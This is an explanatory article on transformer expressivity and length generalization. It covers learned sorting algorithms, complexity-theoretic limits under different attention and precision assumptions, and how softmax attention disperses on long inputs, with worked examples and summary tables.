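# Why algorithms learned by transformers fail on longer inputs and at limited numerical precision

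## What it means for a transformer to learn an algorithm

A transformer is the kind of neural network used in almost all current large language models. It computes an output from a sequence of tokens, such as words, digits or brackets, using a fixed set of learned numbers called weights. Researchers often train small transformers on tasks with a known correct procedure, such as sorting or adding, to find out whether the models learn that procedure or only something that gives the same outputs on the training data.

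Transformers that perform equally well on their training task can have learned different algorithms. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers to sort lists of 16 different whole numbers. The networks reached 100% accuracy early, and training continued well past that point, with fresh random lists throughout. When tested on longer lists, some networks still sorted almost perfectly, while others got steadily worse as the lists grew. All the networks had the same design and saw the same training data in the same order, but their different random starting weights had led them to learn different sorting procedures. In one batch of 100 networks, 74 were the kind that got worse on longer lists.

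### Inside one layer

A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Most designs also include a positional encoding, which marks each token's position. Designs without one, such as the sorting networks above, are called NoPE, for "no positional encoding".

Then comes attention. An attention head multiplies the vector at each position *i* by three learned matrices, which gives a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. The rest takes three steps, which Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, write out in the form most theorists use:

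1. The attention score of position *j* for position *i* is sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √m, where m is the number of entries in a key.
2. Softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1: αᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σᵣ exp(sᵢᵣ).
3. The head outputs the weighted average of the values, Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ.

Suppose three positions have scores 2, 0 and 0. Softmax gives the first about 79% of the weight and the others a little under 11% each. The exponential of a finite number is always positive, so no visible position gets a weight of exactly zero. Theorists often work with an idealization called hard attention, in which the head reads only the top-scoring position. In uniform attention, the other extreme, all scores are equal, so the head computes a plain average over the visible positions.

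Only positions up to and including *i* are visible to position *i*, because language models generate text from left to right. Causal masking enforces this by setting the scores of all later positions to minus infinity, which softmax turns into weights of zero.

The transformer adds the head's output to the vector at that position and passes the sum through a feed-forward network, which multiplies it by a matrix, adds a constant vector, replaces negative entries with zero, then multiplies by a second matrix and adds a second constant vector. It applies the same feed-forward weights to each position separately, so only attention moves information between positions. Attention and the feed-forward network together make one layer, and the number of layers is the depth.

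A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so a two-layer transformer makes two passes over a list of any length, while a textbook sorting routine makes more passes over a longer list. A longer input gives the transformer more positions to process in parallel but no more sequential steps. It therefore cannot directly run a loop with an arbitrary number of rounds, as *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) points out. Its only loop is outside the layers, where the network writes a token, takes that token back in as input, and runs again.

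### Length generalization

A transformer's weights do not specify an input length. Positional encodings aside, the weights of a network trained on inputs of 16 numbers also define an answer for 200 numbers, though that answer may be wrong. Length generalization means staying correct on inputs longer than the training length, which is the length of the longest input used in training. Zhou and colleagues give the example of training on 10-digit additions and testing on 20-digit ones.

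Papers test length generalization over different ranges. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, train on lengths up to 50 and test up to 150. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, train on sizes up to 32 and test up to 256. Papers also differ in what they count as success. Altabaa and colleagues count a task as solved if at least one trained network, out of several designs with five random starts each, scores at least 90% of the way from chance to perfect at every size tested. A claim that a transformer length-generalizes can therefore mean different things, and it seldom means that the transformer is always right.

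An algorithm gives the right answer for every input of every size. High test accuracy is a much weaker requirement, since the test inputs come from the same source as the training inputs. A lookup table could meet it at a single small size, because there are only 256 strings of 8 bits and a large enough network can memorize them. Memorizing all of the roughly 10⁷⁷ strings of 256 bits is impossible. Test accuracy is also a poor measure of performance on rare inputs. The failing sorters of Gatmiry and colleagues have trouble with shuffled runs of consecutive integers. A list of 32 such integers has an expected frequency of about 10⁻³⁹ in random data, so a random test set will almost certainly not contain one. Inputs like this are out of distribution, meaning unlike the training data, even when lists of the same length appeared in training. The numbers in a list also have to lie closer together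 as the list gets longer.

Accuracy can also fall with length simply because a longer output gives the network more chances to make a mistake. A network that gets each output token right 99.9% of the time, with independent mistakes, sorts 98% of 16-number lists without error but only 77% of 256-number lists. Zhou and colleagues do not expect any trained network to extend perfectly to unbounded lengths, partly because of noisy optimization and finite precision. An experiment can show that a network has not learned the algorithm, but it can't quite show that the network has learned it, because it tests only finitely many lengths.

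### The recurring tasks

A handful of tasks, besides sorting, come up again and again in this research.

| Task | What the network must work out | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Parity | Is the number of 1s odd? | 1 0 1 1 → yes |
| Majority | Are at least half the symbols 1? | 1 0 1 1 0 → yes |
| Copying without repeats | Reproduce a string of distinct symbols | c a d b → c a d b |
| Copying with repeats | Reproduce a string in which symbols recur | a b a c → a b a c |
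| Addition | The sum of two numbers | 1101 + 0110 → 10011 |
| Dyck-1 | Do brackets of one type balance? | ( ) → yes |
| Dyck-2 | Do brackets of two types balance and nest? | ( [ ) ] → no |
| k-hop induction | Follow k lookups through the string | b d a c b a b → a for one hop, c for two |

In the last row, the first hop starts at the final symbol, b, goes back to its most recent earlier occurrence, and moves one place to the right, to a. The second hop starts from this a, goes back to the earlier a, and again moves one place to the right, to c.

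Several of these tasks are similar but require different computations. Flipping any single bit changes the parity of a string, but it changes the majority only when the numbers of 0s and 1s are nearly equal. To copy a string without repeated symbols, a network can find the symbol it has just written in the input and output the one after it. If symbols repeat, the one it has just written may appear in several places, so this lookup no longer determines which symbol comes next. A running count of open brackets is enough to decide Dyck-1, but Dyck-2 requires knowing the type of the most recent bracket still open.

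The wording varies between papers. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines parity as the set of strings of a's and b's with an even number of a's, which is the same problem with yes and no swapped. For brackets, Altabaa and colleagues have the network predict which tokens may legally come next, because it is hard to choose unbalanced strings that the network can't distinguish from balanced ones by a shortcut.

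### How a computer stores a real number

The formulas above assume exact real numbers, but hardware approximates them using a binary version of scientific notation. For example, 6.5 is stored as +1.625 × 2². One bit holds the sign, some bits hold the exponent (here 2), and the rest hold the fractional part of the significand (.625). The number of exponent bits determines the range of values that can be stored, and the number of significand bits determines how finely spaced those values are.

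| Format | Sign bits | Exponent bits | Significand bits | Next number after 1 | Whole numbers exact up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| float32 | 1 | 8 | 23 | 1.00000012 | 16,777,216 |
| float16 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 1.00098 | 2,048 |
| bfloat16 | 1 | 8 | 7 | 1.0078 | 256 |

Of the two 16-bit formats, float16 has finer steps but a maximum of 65,504, while bfloat16 has about the same range as float32 but very coarse steps. In bfloat16, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256. Practitioners accept this imprecision to gain speed and save memory. Altabaa and colleagues, for example, train in a mixture of bfloat16 and higher precision.

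Theorists usually ignore the details of number formats and consider only the number of bits. With fixed precision, the number of bits stays the same regardless of input length. With log precision, it grows in proportion to the logarithm of the input length, which is about what it takes to write down a count or a position. Kolaitis and Sengupta describe log precision as a common choice in the theory, but any actual number format has fixed precision.

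### What a mechanistic explanation claims

Researchers explain a trained network mechanistically by identifying some of its parts and claiming that those parts compute the answer by specified steps. Together, the parts are called a model circuit. (A Boolean circuit is a network of logic gates, which complexity theorists use to bound what transformers can compute.) Claiming that a network computes its answers this way is stronger than claiming that the answers are correct, and researchers have a few standard ways to check it. Gatmiry and colleagues use versions of most of them.

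The simplest test is ablation, which means disabling or replacing a component to see what depends on it. When researchers removed the second attention layer from transformers trained to sort, some networks kept their full accuracy and the rest fell to about zero. In patching, a researcher overwrites a value inside the network, typically with one recorded on a different input, and checks that the output changes as the explanation predicts. Gatmiry and colleagues did something similar in the networks that need the second attention layer, making that layer attend to a number they chose. The network then output that number almost every time, except where neighbouring values were very close together.

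The third check is agreement. If the explanation is right, removing the parts it implies are redundant should not change the network's answers. In 17 networks, the researchers deleted the first attention layer's output after the feed-forward network had used it, and at least 98.5% of predictions on random lists stayed the same.

All of these measurements use a sample of inputs, and the choice of sample can determine the result. Some sorters fail on random lists when their second attention layer is removed. In many of them, removing the layer does no harm where the next number is exactly one higher than the current one, so testing only lists of consecutive numbers would have suggested that the layer does nothing.

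### Majority, by hand

A transformer that computes majority can be built by hand, without training. On the string 1 0 1 1 0, a single head whose query and key matrices contain only zeros gives every symbol a score of 0. Since exp(0) = 1, the last position gives each of the five symbols a weight of 1/5. If the value at each position is the symbol itself, the head outputs the average of the symbols. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025) lists this uniform average among its standard constructions. Under causal masking, each position averages only the symbols up to that point, which gives 1, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and finally 3/5. The feed-forward network subtracts one half, which leaves 0.1 at the last position, and because this is positive, the answer is yes. If the third symbol were 0, the average would be 2/5, the result would be −0.1, and the answer would be no.

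Two steps fully explain the model's behavior: the head averages the symbols, and the feed-forward network compares the average with one half. Ablating the head supports this explanation, because the last position can then use only its own symbol, and guessing that symbol gives the right answer on 22 of the 32 possible strings of length five. In exact arithmetic, the same construction decides majority at every odd length, and adding a rule for ties extends it to even lengths.

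Training can produce a solution much like the hand-built head. In *On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention* (2023), a one-layer transformer trained to name the most frequent token in a sequence learned to give equal attention to every position. Yet in *Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers* (2026), networks trained on majority with strings of at most 11 symbols average 83.8% accuracy at length 111. Expressivity is what some setting of the weights could compute, while learnability is what training on a feasible amount of data does find. The hand-built head shows that a transformer can express majority, but not whether training will find a solution.

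Even the hand-built head is guaranteed to be correct only with exact arithmetic. In a string of 513 symbols, the average is 0.50097 if 257 of them are 1s and 0.49903 if 256 are. Both averages round to 0.5 in bfloat16, so the network must give the same answer to two strings that need opposite ones. Checking an explanation on five symbols would not have revealed this problem.

Why do models that seem to have learned an algorithm fail on longer inputs? And can researchers rely on an explanation of a model's behavior for long inputs if they have checked it only on short ones?

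## The view that a fixed transformer cannot express the algorithm

For some tasks, no setting of a transformer's weights gives the right answer at every input length. A transformer trained on such a task may seem to run a correct algorithm on short inputs, but it must fail at some longer length, whatever its training data and however long it trains.

Theorists prove results of this kind by comparing transformers with Boolean circuits of constant depth, since a transformer's depth is also fixed. Each circuit takes inputs of only one length, so solving a problem requires a family of circuits, one for each length n. A problem is in AC0 if it can be solved in constant depth by NOT gates and AND and OR gates with any number of inputs, with the number of gates growing at most polynomially in n. TC0 also allows gates that take a majority vote of their inputs. Parity and majority are both in TC0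 but not in AC0, as Furst, Saxe and Sipser proved for parity in 1984.

An upper bound is a theorem that transformers of a certain kind can solve only problems in a certain class. The class depends mainly on how attention works and how many bits are used to store each number.

### Hard attention and parity

Hahn (2019) proved in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* that no transformer with hard attention can compute parity for every input length. The proof fixes a few input bits so that the network attends to them rather than to the others.

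For each position, a head in the first layer reads only the one position with the highest score. Every position has a maximum score it could get from this head, which it reaches with either a 0 or a 1. If we rank the positions by their maximum scores and set one near the top to the bit that earns its maximum, the head can never read a position ranked lower, whatever the other bits are.

The same fixed bits must work for the heads at every position. Hahn sets bits at random and uses a lemma from probability theory to show that some way of fixing a small share of the bits works for every head. Each vector in the first layer then depends on only a bounded number of the remaining free bits. Repeating the step removes the later layers one at a time. Afterwards, 90% of the bits might still be free, but the network's answer depends on at most c of them, where c does not grow with n. On a long enough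 input, some free bit therefore has no effect on the answer. Flipping it changes the parity, so the network gets one of the two strings wrong.

The same argument rules out Dyck-1 and therefore Dyck-2. It doesn't apply to tasks where one symbol can determine the answer. For example, a head can check that a string contains only 1s by looking for a 0.

Later papers extended this to whole classes of problems. *Formal Language Recognition by Hard Attention Transformers* (2022) shows that hard-attention transformers can compute only what is in AC0, which excludes both parity and majority. *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* (2023) proves the result in its title for transformers with causal masking and no positional encoding. A language here is the set of strings for which the answer is yes. It is star-free if a regular expression can describe it using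 union, concatenation and complement but not the star, which stands for unlimited repetition. Star-free languages can be defined by the order of events, but not by counting in cycles, as parity is. They include bracket strings up to a fixed nesting depth.

Real transformers use softmax, which gives every visible position some weight, so fixing a few input bits can't stop the network from attending to the others. For softmax attention, Hahn proved a weaker result, that changing one input symbol changes the network's final vector by an amount that shrinks at least as fast as 1/n. As strings get longer, the probability the network assigns to either parity therefore approaches 1/2. Its accuracy need not fall, because an answer still counts as correct if the right parity's probability is only slightly above 1/2.

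### A transformer that computes parity

Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, built a softmax transformer with exactly this tiny lean. It has two layers with two heads each, no causal masking, and an extra token at position 0 that collects the answer. Let n be the number of tokens including the extra one, and k the number of 1s. The positional encoding gives position i the number i/n and a marker for whether i is even or odd. On the string 1 0 1 1 0, n is 6 and k is 3, and the network works as follows:

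1. A head with uniform attention computes k/n = 3/6 and 1/n = 1/6.
2. At each position, the feed-forward network compares i/n with k/n. It writes 1/n at the position whose number equals k and zero everywhere else, so only position 3 gets 1/6.
3. In the second layer, one head favours odd positions and the other favours even ones. The network subtracts the second head's reading from the first's. Since position 3 is odd, the result is positive, and the answer is that k is odd.

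When n is even, the final number is 2·tanh(c)/n² for odd k and −2·tanh(c)/n² for even k. The constant c sets how much more the two heads attend to their own positions than to others. With c = 1, the result is 0.042 in the example and about 0.0000015 at n = 1,000. The sign is still right, and the network classified every test string correctly at lengths from 1 to 1,000.

The construction needs more precision as n grows, because step 2 works only if the network can distinguish k/n from (k + 1)/n, which takes about log₂ n bits. The construction also needs the encoding i/n, which depends on the length of the whole input, so a model that generates text from left to right could not compute it in advance. Chiang and Cholak could restore full confidence with layer normalization, which rescales each vector, but only by leaving out a small constant that every implementation they knew of adds for numerical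 stability.

They also trained transformers of the same shape on parity, and none learned it. Their own solution is very hard to find by gradient descent. When they varied the one weight that computes k/n, the error oscillated so rapidly that even a small change to that weight would make the solution difficult to recover.

### Log precision and the limits of fixed depth

With log precision, transformers can count, and the upper bound rises from AC0 to TC0. *Saturated Transformers are Constant-Depth Threshold Circuits* (2021) proved a TC0 bound for heads that average over all the positions tied for the top score, and *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) proved one for log-precision transformers. Most of a layer is arithmetic on a few short numbers. The hard step is adding up n terms in the attention average, which majority gates can do in constant depth. *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision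 Transformers* (2022) expresses the limit in logic by showing that any log-precision transformer classifier is equivalent to a sentence of first-order logic with an added quantifier meaning "for at least half".

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* attributes the limit to how much of their work transformers do in parallel, which also makes them practical to train at scale. Any equally parallel architecture would probably have similar limits.

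Parity is in TC0, so a task that log-precision transformers cannot express has to be harder. The standard example is the word problem of S5, the group of all 120 ways to rearrange five objects. The input is a list of rearrangements, and the task is to work out their combined effect. A machine that reads from left to right can do this easily, because it only has to store which of the 120 arrangements it has reached. Parity is the same problem with two objects, where each token either swaps them or leaves them alone. Counting the swaps is enough for parity because their order doesn't matter, but the order of the rearrangements does matter with five objects.

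David Barrington showed in the 1980s that the S5 problem is as hard as any problem in NC1, the class that circuits of two-input gates can solve in depth proportional to log n. His proof represents "false" as the rearrangement that leaves all five objects in place, and "true" as one that moves them all around a cycle. If a is the cycle for one statement and b is the cycle for another, applying a, b, the reverse of a, and the reverse of b computes the AND of the two statements. If either statement is false, its two moves do nothing and the other two cancel out. If both are true and a and b are well chosen, the result is another cycle of all five objects, which can feed into the next gate.

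Each level of gates multiplies the length of the list by at most four, so a circuit whose depth is proportional to log n becomes a list of polynomial length. If TC0 circuits could solve the S5 problem, they could therefore solve every problem in NC1, and the two classes would be equal. The method fails with four or fewer objects, because repeating the construction eventually leaves every object in place.

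If TC0 and NC1 differ, no log-precision transformer of fixed depth solves the S5 problem at every length. Theorists expect them to differ, but the question was still open in autumn 2026. In August, Kolaitis and Sengupta listed as unsolved whether TC0 equals the class of all problems solvable in polynomial time. A proof that TC0 differs from NC1 would have settled that question. Altabaa and colleagues still treated the difference as a conjecture in October. Hahn had met the same obstacle, since proving that softmax transformers cannot evaluate Boolean formulas perfectly would solve a similar major open problem.

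### Fixed precision

Let f be the smallest positive number in a fixed-precision format. Rounding to the nearest available number turns any attention weight below f/2 into zero. A head with uniform attention gives each of n positions a weight of 1/n, so once n is greater than 2/f, every weight rounds to zero and the head outputs zero whatever the input is. With any other scores, the weights still add up to 1 before rounding, so at most 2/f of them can be f/2 or larger and stay nonzero. The head can therefore attend to only a bounded number of positions at a time, and it can't count over the whole of a long input.

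*Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models* (Li and Cotterell, 2025) studies softmax transformers with fixed precision throughout, no positional encoding, and masking that lets each position see only earlier ones. It shows that these transformers compute exactly what can be expressed in a logic that can look across the string only by checking whether something was true at some earlier position. Equivalently, they match finite automata that never return to a state after leaving it. Such an automaton can check that a, b and c occur in that order, but it can't compute parity, which requires switching back and forth between "even" and "odd", or track brackets, even up to a fixed nesting depth.

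Even checking whether an a has occurred earlier is difficult for these transformers. A head that spreads its weight over all earlier a's works when there are few of them, but when there are too many, the weights round to zero and the answer wrongly becomes no. Li and Cotterell fix this with a second layer. The first layer marks every a at which the head still detects an earlier a. Only a bounded number of positions are marked, because the head fails once there are too many earlier a's, so a second head can search for the marks without its weights rounding to zero. The answer is yes if the first head detects an a or the second finds a mark.

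Kolaitis and Sengupta note that fixed-precision transformers can compute only functions in AC0, even if their vectors get longer with the input. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) shows that constant-precision transformers compute exactly AC0 when given polynomially many pause tokens, which are filler tokens that give the network extra positions to compute in. Without pause tokens, they compute strictly less.

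Where the rounding happens makes a big difference. In *Tighter Bounds on the Expressivity of Transformer Encoders*, Chiang, Cholak and Pillay (2023) also study fixed precision, but they assume that a head computes its averages exactly and rounds only the results. The upper bound they prove is a logic that can count, which goes beyond AC0 and lies strictly inside TC0, although Kolaitis and Sengupta list this work among the AC0 results. The logic can express that a string has as many 0s as 1s, but not that all the 0s come first, because it can't compare two positions and can use only the remainder when a position number is divided by some fixed number.

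*Counting Like Transformers* (2024) uses masked attention to add order to a logic of this kind, and uniform attention to count. According to *Knee-Deep in C-RASP* (2025), transformers with causal masking and rounding everywhere except inside attention are exactly as powerful as C-RASP, a small programming language built on counting over prefixes. The paper also proves that deeper transformers of this kind can solve problems that shallower ones cannot, so a network with too few layers may be unable to solve a task even if C-RASP can express it.

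| Assumption | What the transformers can compute | Possible, or not ruled out | Impossible at every length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard attention, no masking | Only problems in AC0 | Checking for all 1s | Parity, majority |
| Hard attention, causal masking, NoPE | Exactly the star-free languages | Brackets up to a fixed depth | Parity, majority |
| Fixed precision throughout, softmax, strict masking, NoPE | Exactly past-only temporal logic | Checking that a, b and c occur in order | Brackets up to a fixed depth |
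| Fixed precision throughout, with polynomially many pause tokens | Exactly AC0 | Brackets up to a fixed depth | Parity, majority |
| Fixed precision except inside attention, causal masking | Exactly C-RASP | Majority | Parity |
| Log precision | Only problems in TC0 | Parity, majority | S5 word problem, if TC0 and NC1 differ |

### Networks that grow with the input

These limits apply to a single network as its inputs get longer and longer. They don't determine how large a network must be to handle inputs up to a given length. In *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, Brösamle and Eckstein (2026) construct, for any regular language (one that a finite automaton recognizes) and any maximum length, a softmax transformer that is correct up to that length. Its depth and width grow only with the logarithm of the maximum length.

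The S5 problem needs an automaton with 120 states, so the construction covers it. The network combines neighbouring rearrangements in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on. Ten rounds are enough for a list of 1,024 rearrangements.

Brösamle and Eckstein round both the attention weights and the vectors between steps, which they say closely matches practice. The rounding does not break the algorithm because all the values passed from layer to layer are meant to be −1, 0 or 1, and an extra feed-forward network after each attention step corrects any value that is off by at most a quarter. They calculate that bfloat16 is precise enough for contexts of up to about 10³⁸ tokens. Rounding can break earlier log-precision constructions at short lengths even with 32-bit numbers.

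They also compared the two remedies, a larger network and higher precision, by training small transformers to solve Sudokus by writing out every step of a search. Six-layer networks trained on solutions of up to 16,384 tokens started doing badly long before they reached that length, while eight-layer networks did well throughout. Giving the six-layer networks 32-bit numbers instead of bfloat16 made almost no difference. This suggests that depth limited performance on this task and precision did not. It doesn't prove that six layers could not express the search, because longer training also helped somewhat and a deeper network may be easier to train. The failures also occurred within the range of training lengths, so they were not failures of length generalization.

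### Failure at infinity and failure at length 50

The impossibility theorems concern all input lengths n and imply very little about any particular n. Each time Hahn's proof for parity removes a layer, the number of bits that a vector can depend on grows from c to c(2ᶜkH + 1), where H is the number of heads and k is a constant that has to be large for the proof to work. Even if k were only 10, c would grow from 1 to 21 after one layer and to about 440 million after two in a network with one head per layer. The proof would then not rule out a two-layer network that computes parity on strings shorter than about 440 million bits.

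The underflow argument also applies only to very long inputs. The smallest positive number in float16 is about 6 × 10⁻⁸, so uniform weights round to zero only at around 34 million positions. In bfloat16, this happens at about 10⁴⁰ positions. Other rounding errors appear on much shorter inputs, as in the majority example with 513 symbols, but they depend on how a particular network stores its numbers, so they do not show that every network must fail.

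The automata of Li and Cotterell show how a limit at infinity becomes a failure at some finite length. On a string of 1s, an automaton that never returns to a state it has left must eventually stop changing state, after which it gives the same answer for odd and even counts. Before that, it can pass through a long chain of different states and get parity right. Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, put a finite bound on the length of such chains for an automaton that compares two fixed-precision transformers. If the two transformers agree on every string up to the bound, they agree on every string. But they also prove that any valid bound must grow at least in proportion to the number of values the number format can store, which is about 65,000 for a 16-bit format. The limit therefore takes effect at a finite length, but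 nothing in the theory places that length near 50.

The best experimental support for the view also comes from Li and Cotterell, who trained transformers on languages both inside and outside their class. The networks generalized to longer strings with 100% accuracy on every language inside the class, and made errors on languages outside it regardless of the learning rate or random seed. The match is striking, but a task that no fixed transformer can solve at every length can also be hard to learn at short lengths. Altabaa and colleagues found that transformers fail on parity even on their training data, which suggests an obstacle in training rather than a limit on what the weights could express. They also found that trained transformers learn majority and length-generalize on it. Majority is outside AC0, so no transformer with fixed precision throughout can compute it at every length, but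 their longest inputs were too short for this limit to matter.

An upper bound is even less informative about tasks inside the class, since it only leaves open whether a transformer can express them. TC0 contains parity, but transformers still fail to learn it in training. Across the seven theories that Altabaa and colleagues tested, predictions that a task is hard were right much more often than predictions that it is easy.

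If the theorems show that a given kind of network cannot express a task, then any mechanistic explanation claiming that such a network computes the task correctly at every length is false, however well it holds up on short inputs. But many of the observed failures must have another cause. For example, the failing sorting networks of Gatmiry and colleagues had the same design as the ones that kept working on longer lists, so that design can express a suitable procedure.

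## The view that attention spreads too thin on long inputs

An attention head can give the right position the highest score and still output mostly the values of wrong positions. Softmax makes the output a weighted average, and on a long input the many low-scoring positions can together outweigh the right one. On this view, a network that fails on longer inputs has often learned the right comparison, but the averaging dilutes the value from the right position. Unlike most of the impossibility theorems, this explanation applies at lengths that researchers test, from a few dozen positions upwards.

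### Why softmax has to spread

In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025) call this effect dispersion and prove that it must happen. Suppose all of a head's scores lie between a lowest value m and a highest value M, and let d = M − m be the spread. In the softmax formula, the numerator is at most exp(M) and each of the n terms in the sum is at least exp(m), so a position's weight is at most exp(M) / (n · exp(m)) = exp(d)/n. Swapping the two extremes gives a lower limit of exp(−d)/n. Every weight α therefore satisfies

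exp(−d)/n ≤ α ≤ exp(d)/n.

If d stays the same as n grows, every weight shrinks in proportion to 1/n, including the weight of the right position.

A finite vocabulary keeps d bounded as n grows. It gives finitely many starting vectors, which fit inside a closed, bounded region. A feed-forward network is continuous, so it maps that region to another closed, bounded one. A head outputs an average of values, so its output stays within their convex hull. After any number of layers, the vectors still lie in a region whose size does not depend on n, so the queries, keys and scores are bounded too. Once n exceeds exp(d)/ε, every position's weight is below ε. The argument assumes that the model's parameters and the attention formula stay the same at every length, and that no positional signal grows without limit.

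For some heads, the bound may matter only on very long inputs. Veličković and colleagues measured the spread in Google's Gemma models on a code file of about 4,000 tokens. In the 2-billion-parameter model, it averaged 5.7 across heads, which allows at most about 7% of the weight on any one of those tokens. But the widest spread was 14.8, enough for a head to put half its weight on one token among 2.6 million.

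### How large the margin has to be

Suppose the right position's attention score exceeds every other position's by 5. Since exp(5) is about 148, its weight in an input of n positions is 148/(148 + n − 1). This is 0.91 at n = 16, 0.5 near n = 149, and 0.13 at n = 1,024. The right position has about 148 times the weight of any other position at every length, but at n = 1,024 the other positions together supply 87% of the output.

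For the right position to keep a share of at least 1 − ε, its margin g must satisfy exp(g) / (exp(g) + n − 1) ≥ 1 − ε, which rearranges to

g ≥ log(n − 1) + log((1 − ε)/ε).

The required margin therefore grows like log n. Keeping 90% of the weight on the right position takes a margin of 4.9 at n = 16, 9.1 at n = 1,024 and 16.0 at n = 1,000,000. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (Bansal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) derives this rule for the worst case, in which every other position scores below the right one by exactly the margin. Positions that score lower than that take less weight. If m other positions score within Δ of the right one, its weight is at most 1/(1 + m · exp(−Δ)), so attention spreads too thin when many positions have scores close to that of the right one.

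Training on short inputs does little to widen the margin between the right position's score and the others beyond what those inputs require. Once the right position has nearly all the attention weight, lowering the other scores further barely changes the output, and the gradient that would lower them may vanish.

### Maximum retrieval

Veličković and colleagues tested dispersion on a task that needs a single lookup. Each item in a set has a random priority between 0 and 1 and belongs to one of ten classes, and the network must name the class of the item with the highest priority. A feed-forward network processes each item, one attention head takes a weighted average of the results, and a second feed-forward network turns the average into an answer. Trained on sets of 5 to 16 items, the networks were right 98.6% of the time at 16 items, 89.7% at 128, 53.8% at 1,024 and 12.4% at 16,384. Guessing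 would be right 10% of the time. The head focused on the right item in small sets, but its weights became closer to uniform as the sets grew.

A model can still answer correctly when the right item gets a low weight. With a margin of 5 and 1,024 items, the right item adds 0.13 to its class's share, and the other items spread the remaining 0.87 almost evenly over all ten classes. The right class gets about 0.21 and each of the others about 0.09, so a suitable final network could still identify it. But this final network has trained only on averages dominated by one or a few items. The right class's lead also shrinks like 1/n, where n is the number of items, while chance differences between the classes shrink only like 1/√n, so in a large enough set the chance differences exceed the lead.

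Accuracy on this task may also fall because larger sets require much finer comparisons than the network made in training. The two highest priorities are on average 1/17 apart in a set of 16 items, but only 1/4,097 apart in a set of 4,096.

### Dispersion, resolution and carried error

*Attention at Absolute Zero* (Mohsenvand, 2026) separates three ways attention fails as inputs grow. Its main tool is temperature, a number that divides all the scores before softmax. Lowering the temperature widens every gap between scores by the same factor, and at zero temperature a head attends only to the top-scoring position, as in hard attention. Running the same trained weights at zero temperature therefore shows whether the network had ranked the positions correctly.

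To isolate dispersion, Mohsenvand used the card game SET, in which three cards form a set if each attribute, such as colour or shape, is either the same on all three or different on all three. The layer had to decide whether any two cards on the table complete a set with a card in hand. Each pair of table cards is a candidate, so 8 cards give 28 candidates and 48 give 1,128. Mohsenvand set the weights by hand so that the scores were always right. With a temperature tuned for 8 cards, the layer failed from 48 cards on. With a temperature that fell as the logarithm of the number of pairs rose, it was right on every deal up to 364 cards.

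Trained networks failed on SET in the same way. Six networks trained on tables of 8 cards averaged 72.0% accuracy at 364 cards, but the same weights reached 99.8% with the softmax at zero temperature. Multiplying their attention scores by 2, 4 and 8 raised accuracy to 83.1%, 98.7% and 99.7%. The networks had learned to recognize sets and failed only because of the softmax average.

Resolution is a head's ability to tell apart candidates that are nearly tied. Mohsenvand trained 20 softmax networks on maximum retrieval and found that an item's score rose with its priority but also included a small offset that depended on its class. In units of priority, the offsets were between 0.0019 and 0.0060. They hardly matter among 16 items, where the top two priorities are usually much further apart, but among thousands of items they often decide which item scores highest. Setting the temperature to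 zero can't fix these errors, because the wrong item has the highest score. The offsets alone predicted each network's zero-temperature accuracy at 4,096 items to within half a percentage point.

The remedy for poor resolution is to compare the priorities directly. For each item, Mohsenvand's layer counts the other items with a higher priority, and the answer is the class of the item whose count is zero. A version trained with a soft count fell to 42% accuracy at 4,096 items when read at a nonzero temperature. Read at zero temperature, the same weights gave the right answer on at least 99.96% of sets of every size. This result is the most direct support for the view's central claim, because the comparisons were almost perfect and the errors came from reading them at a nonzero temperature.

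| Network trained on at most 16 items | Accuracy at 4,096 items, nonzero temperature | Same weights, zero temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax over learned scores | 17.6% | 36.3% |
| Direct comparisons, trained with a soft count | 42% | at least 99.96% |
| Direct comparisons, trained with an exact count | not applicable | at least 99.95% |

The softmax networks of Veličković and colleagues scored 22.6% at this size. Those in the first row did worse, so the cause of their errors matters more than their exact accuracy. Dispersion only partly explains these errors, although this kind of failure is a famous example of dispersion.

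Carried error affects looped networks, which apply the same layer repeatedly and pass real-valued vectors from one round to the next. Mohsenvand measured it on depth-first search, where the network must identify each node's parent, the node from which the search reached it. At the depths seen in training, the correct parent's score led by about 15. At greater depths the lead fell to between −0.6 and 4.4, and the network picks the wrong parent when the lead is negative. Zero temperature does not stop this drift either. Rebuilding the vectors in every round from the original input and a set of yes-or-no bits does stop it, because no real numbers are carried between rounds. An ordinary language model that writes out its steps also passes on discrete tokens, so its mistakes accumulate as wrong tokens instead.

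### Dispersion in language models

Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues looked for the same effect in a language model with 0.6 billion parameters in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026). They trained it to read 256 documents and output the code of the one that answers a query. On web-search questions, it was right 95.8% of the time with 500 documents and 0.2% of the time with 10,000, about a million tokens. In the layer where the model selects the first digit of its answer, the right document's share of the attention output fell from 0.91 to 0.01. The total output shrank by only 36%, so the layer still passed on a strong signal, but almost all of it came from the wrong documents.

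With 5,000 documents, at least one of the layer's 16 heads ranked the right document first for 33% of queries, while the model named it for 18.8%. The 33% overstates what the model could achieve using the heads' rankings, because it would also have to identify which head was right. With 10,000 documents, at least one head ranked the right document first for only 8% of queries. Dispersion therefore explains only part of the loss, because the attention scores also became worse at identifying the right document.

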